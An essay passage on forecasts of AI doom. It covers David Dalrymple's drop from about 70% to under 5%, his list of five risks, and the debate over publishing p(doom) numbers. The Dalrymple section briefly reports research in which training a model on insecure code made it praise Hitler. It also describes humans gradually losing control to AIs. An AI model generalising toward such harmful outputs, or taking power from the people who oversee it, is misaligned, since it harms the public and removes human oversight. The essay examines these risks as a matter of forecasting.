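Only survivors can judge a forecast of AI doom, so someone who gives a low number, unlike someone who gives a high one, faces almost no consequences later. The consequences come now, and they are worst for someone who works among worried people. A researcher on a safety team is therefore pushed toward a higher number, and a columnist with a general audience toward a lower one, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

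### Dalrymple's move from about 70% to under 5%

David Dalrymple publicly accepted the drawbacks of stating a low number. Until 2026 he directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British government programme built on the assumption that people can't trust advanced AI and must contain it. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he put his p(doom) at less than 5%. The episode's introduction gives his 2022 figure as "in the seventies", but Anthropic's model Fable 5 wrote it for the host, so that figure is less certain than the later one.

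A fall from 70% to 5% takes evidence of about 44 to 1, or 3.8 units of log-odds. Dalrymple relied partly on his own questioning of each new language model since GPT-2, to see whether it was becoming wise. He thought none was until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 began to do well. He also cited research in which training a model to write insecure code made it praise Hitler. He takes this to show that models represent good and evil as a single direction, so that training one virtue should strengthen the others. He admitted that this research influenced him less than "my non empirical vibes".

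He divides the remaining 5% into five risks of about 1% each:

1. He is wrong that AIs tend towards wisdom.
2. Solar farms that power AI crowd out the land people need to grow food.
3. Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills everyone.
4. A country attacks with a military AI, wrongly believing that it has the advantage.
5. Two strong and violent coalitions, each with powerful AIs, go to war.

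The list omits biological humans gradually losing power to AIs, an outcome that many people would put at the top. Dalrymple considers this "100% inevitable" over the next century and says it is not necessarily bad. His p(doom) is under 5% by his own definition, but someone with the same beliefs who counts humanity's permanent loss of control as doom, and allows a hundred years for it, would have a p(doom) of nearly 100%. His figure is therefore a poor comparison for Kokotajlo's 70%. He says he has expected this loss of power since childhood, so it probably doesn't account for the fall since 2022.

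Dalrymple's motives are no easier to read than anyone else's. He gave up the premise of his own programme, which someone protecting his position would not do. But he now works on training AIs to be wise, and that work depends on his new view being right as much as the old programme depended on the old one. The introduction includes a warning about its own author, since Dalrymple praises Fable 5 and the model notes that his thesis "flatters me".

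### Whether to publish a number at all

People who favour publishing estimates say that numbers make disagreement visible. Alexander wrote his 2026 list because someone had misrepresented his views on AI. It contains dozens of probabilities and a form where readers can enter their own, and he promised to think hard about any of his that all the smart people disagreed with. Readers can work out from the separate figures that his 20% becomes 44% on a broader definition of doom. If he had written only "I'm fairly worried", they could not have seen that or his disagreement with Kokotajlo.

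Opponents reply that putting a number on a guess gives it undeserved authority, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint. Shendruk adds that people trust such a figure because of the speaker's reputation, not because of any method. If so, the harm grows with the speaker's fame, and an estimate from an anonymous survey does less harm than one from a Nobel laureate on television.

Harford's doubt is different, because it would apply even to an accurate number. He describes a computer maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask what form it would take. Even if their forecast had been perfect, they would still have been preparing to sell mainframes to people who were about to buy laptops. He wonders whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

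The two sides are partly talking about different practices. Alexander's list includes reasons for each figure and opens them to criticism, while a lone percentage in a headline does neither. The list is also preferable because twenty connected numbers are harder to shade strategically than one. Someone who lowers her headline figure to sound sensible must also lower some of the others, and a careful reader may notice that they no longer fit together.

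Even so, a number can distract readers from a plainer statement beside it. Nobody can check Hubinger's 10% until 2036 at the earliest, and perhaps not then. In his next sentence, he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. That claim was about the present, so the company's critics could ask it for a plan that week.
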